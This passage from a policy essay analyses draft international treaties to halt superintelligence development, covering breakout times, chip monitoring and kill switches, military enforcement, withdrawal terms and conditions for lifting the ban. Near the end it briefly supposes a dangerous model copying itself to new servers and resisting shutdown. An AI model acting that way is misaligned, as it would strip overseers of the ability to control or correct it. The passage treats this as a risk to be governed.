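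A run of 10²⁴ FLOP could be over in six hours, before any council could act. Under both texts, an accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the accusation and five days to explain itself. If the council then orders a challenge inspection, the state has another 24 hours to open the site. The texts also suggest that inspectors should be able to reach every declared site within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. Only measures already in place could stop such a run, such as resident inspectors, slow links between groups of chips or a switch that cuts the power. Missing one run of this size would be tolerable today, but less so as algorithms improve.

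The longer training run leaves more time to respond. If a rival complained on the first day, received an explanation on the sixth and persuaded the council to order an inspection on the eighth, inspectors could enter on the ninth, with 108 days of training left. If the state had expelled its resident inspectors, that would probably reveal the training much earlier. Choosing a response would still be difficult, because sanctions seldom change a government's mind within 108 days.

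That time would also shrink quickly if conditions changed. A state with a million H100s would need 12 days for the same run. If the computation needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, then after two years 100,000 chips could match the result in 13 days. Councils should therefore agree on their first responses before any violation occurs, so that sanctions can follow a confirmed breakout within days, without members having to negotiate them from scratch.

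Training time is only part of breakout time. Models trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP already exist and are not superintelligent, so a state would also need better methods, experiments and post-training, and nobody knows how long those would take. One advocate of a pause would set the limits so that the estimated breakout time was two to three years, hoping the true time would be at least one. This approach is modelled on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country a year away from a bomb. The advocate thinks it would probably require destroying the weights of GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's strongest models, as well as limiting chips.

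Others would rather remove the chips than monitor them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if states dismantled existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild enough for ASI. They would still keep the chips so that people can go on using existing models, and they are optimistic that strong inspections, backed by a willingness to enforce the rules, would be enough. Their choice is reasonable if other states would act within weeks, but not if they would hesitate for a year, because monitoring alone would not stop a breakout.

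Scher and colleagues mention three intermediate options: switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters, chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences, and data centres in third countries that could seize them after a violation. Licences would have to be short, because the 100,000 chips could perform 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP during a 30-day licence and 3 × 10²⁵ even during a weekly one. Switches or expiring licences would give a rival power over hospitals and businesses that depend on the chips, and a hacker who found the switch could shut the chips off even if there were no dispute over the treaty.

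### Responding to a violation

Asking the state to explain an odd power reading or a late delivery of chips, for example, would resolve most suspicions. If the explanation didn't settle the matter, the council could order more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what both texts call Protective Actions. As with inspections, the MIRI draft's consensus rule would probably let the United States or China block a finding against itself, so the formal procedure would work best against other states.

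Protective Actions include cyberattacks on AI projects, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. The clause in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lets a member act on credible evidence that any state, inside or outside the treaty, is developing ASI in violation of the treaty's terms or is about to. Force should be a last resort, and except in emergencies the member should first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. A member that acts must limit harm to civilians and publish its aims and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not seize territory or change the other country's government. Members agree not to retaliate against an action that follows these rules, and the council reviews the action afterwards. The MIRI draft keeps the clause almost unchanged.

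Writing this into a treaty could make war more likely. No council has to approve an attack in advance, so a single government could decide that the evidence was credible. A country that thought its data centres might become targets could move them underground or strike first, and a non-party would not have promised to refrain from retaliating. The presumption that anyone who breaks the training limits is trying to build ASI adds to the danger. A run of 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would produce a model weaker than many on sale, could therefore satisfy the first condition for an attack, leaving only the requirement that force be necessary and proportionate.

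Scher and colleagues reply that governments frightened of ASI would use force whether or not a treaty mentioned it. Similar agreements usually do not state this threat. They argue that stating it makes the consequences of a violation clearer, which should deter more states, and lets drafters limit when and how members may attack. Barnett expects leaders worried enough to halt their own AI development to be willing to enforce a halt elsewhere too, though he lists weak deterrence among the ways a treaty could fail.

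Precedents support part of this reply, because states have used force over forbidden technology without a clause that permits it. American and British aircraft struck Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors. Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly built by the United States and Israel, destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. But neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, and an attack on a data centre in China or the United States would carry a risk of escalation that those strikes did not.

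The clause allowing attacks is therefore least credible between the United States and China, the two countries whose compliance matters most. Between them, shutdown switches and sanctions agreed in advance are more credible threats than bombing. It would be safer to require a council vote before any attack, except when a training run far above the ordinary limit was already under way.

### Leaving the treaty

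Both texts have unlimited duration, but a member may leave if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. It must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During the notice period, it must send its covered clusters and chip-making machines to a place the treaty's authorities control, or disable them permanently. After leaving, it can still face Protective Actions if it works towards ASI.

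A government that wanted to leave because inspections cost too much might accept these terms, but one that wanted to build ASI would have little reason to, since 12 months is long enough for three successive 117-day training runs. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then tested nuclear weapons despite sanctions. One reader of the MIRI draft called the withdrawal terms undercooked and doubted that a superpower would permanently give up so much power. A drafter replied that the team had no particular expertise in this area and little confidence in the exact terms.

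It is hardest to believe that the United States would follow these terms, because leaving lawfully would require it to dismantle most of an industry worth trillions of dollars. A gentler rule might keep a departing state's chips under inspection during the notice period and switch off those above an agreed number. The state would regain use of them if it decided to stay. This rule would be easier to accept in a crisis and would still prevent a large training run during negotiations. The draft should also specify what happens to the two-member council if one member leaves.

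Even a treaty with no end date may last only a generation. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty of unlimited duration to give up most intermediate-range missiles. The United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of violations, and Russia said in 2025 that it would no longer keep to the limits either.

### When the limits could end

Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest governments look for a field of alignment research that has been solving its problems for years, agreement among experts that its methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse and the spread of dangerous models. Leaders might add conditions about unemployment or concentrated power. A public statement in late 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, asked for a ban on superintelligence until there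 was broad scientific consensus on its safety and "strong public buy-in".

None of these conditions is in the treaty's articles, so whoever can change the rules would decide. Under the book version, a single country could block an amendment to end the ban, but a majority of the council could raise the training limits so far that the ban meant little. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could together end the ban even if every other member objected. Neither arrangement suits a decision that would affect everyone. A vote of the full membership, with both the United States and China in favour, would be slower but easier to defend.

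The evidence would also be hard to collect. Researchers could show that their methods worked on models below the limit, but the treaty would stop them from training the stronger models on which those methods might fail. For this reason, a supporter of Plan A objected online that the MIRI draft has no real exit plan. On this view, safety researchers need capable models to study and to help with the work, and a halt delays both uses. Another participant answered that the treaty creates a body that can approve new development when researchers make a credible safety case, and that a more detailed plan would be guesswork today. The supporter replied that once this body began approving models, the world would be back in something like Plan A.

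Plan A would reach the same goal without the long halt. Larsen, of the AI Futures Project, told Axios that development should happen "over the course of many, many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of in one year. Developers would keep building stronger models as long as they could control them, and use them for safety research. Some of the plan's supporters also doubt that any halt would last. In war games they have played, such agreements often broke down.

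If an agreement had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 60% chance of surviving for ten years but only a 21% chance of surviving for 30. Research that took three decades would probably not finish before the agreement collapsed. But a collapse would do more harm under Plan A, because companies would already have stronger models when they resumed the race.

Scher and colleagues agree that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they want the treaty to allow for one lasting decades because nobody knows how hard alignment is, and governments can shorten a long halt more easily than they can extend a short one. They also distrust the plan to have AI systems do the safety research, because a system capable enough to solve alignment may itself be unsafe, and a weaker one may not be able to solve it. That argument leaves out a middle range of models that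 are useful to researchers and still controllable, but neither side can show how wide that range is.

The two approaches could be combined by lifting the limits in steps. After several years of research, the parties could let one monitored project train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP and spend a year testing it, then allow 10²⁶ and later 10²⁷ if the safety methods had worked each time. The three steps would take at least three years, and only the last would exceed today's largest training run. A failed test would return the limit to the previous step. Governments would have to agree on the tests beforehand, because people who had spent years on a model would find reasons to call a bad result acceptable.

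### What delay would close off

Barnett objects to governments postponing all of this until the danger is clearer, arguing that several developments would make a later treaty far harder to enforce and that some of them would be nearly impossible to undo.

| How hard it would be to reverse | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better training algorithms, new kinds of AI that need much less computing power, and the training or release of a catastrophically dangerous model |
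| Difficult | Large numbers of untracked chips, chip factories in many more countries, efficient training across scattered sites, failed research restrictions, economic dependence on AI, and a more divided world |
| Reversible | Flawed chip monitoring, lobbying by AI companies, refusal to admit inspectors, and unwillingness to enforce the rules |

The table ranks developments by how hard they would be to undo, not by how likely they are. Chips are already spreading through smuggling and ordinary sales, and AI companies keep publishing better ways to train across scattered sites. A dangerous model would change the task most, especially if it could copy itself to new servers and resist being shut down. Controlling it might then take extreme measures. Barnett cites a RAND report that considered high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the internet's basic infrastructure, but notes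 that even these could fail because some data centres are shielded.

Political support for a treaty could rise or fall. As companies and armies come to rely on AI, restricting it will become more disruptive, and a war between the United States and China could end talks. But job losses or a serious accident could make voters more willing to accept limits. Waiting might then produce the support that Scher and colleagues say is missing today, but by then the technical means of enforcing a treaty may have weakened.

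Barnett admits none of these developments has a clear point of no return. He concludes that governments should act early, but the same uncertainty means they can't know how much time an early treaty would save. His case is stronger for preparation than for an immediate halt. He recommends that new chips report their location through a feature owners can't turn off, that small buyers rent computing power instead of buying chips, and that governments restrict the spread of chip-making machines. He would also require developers to report dangerous capabilities and incidents. None of these steps stops a training run, so a government could take them before deciding whether it wants a treaty.
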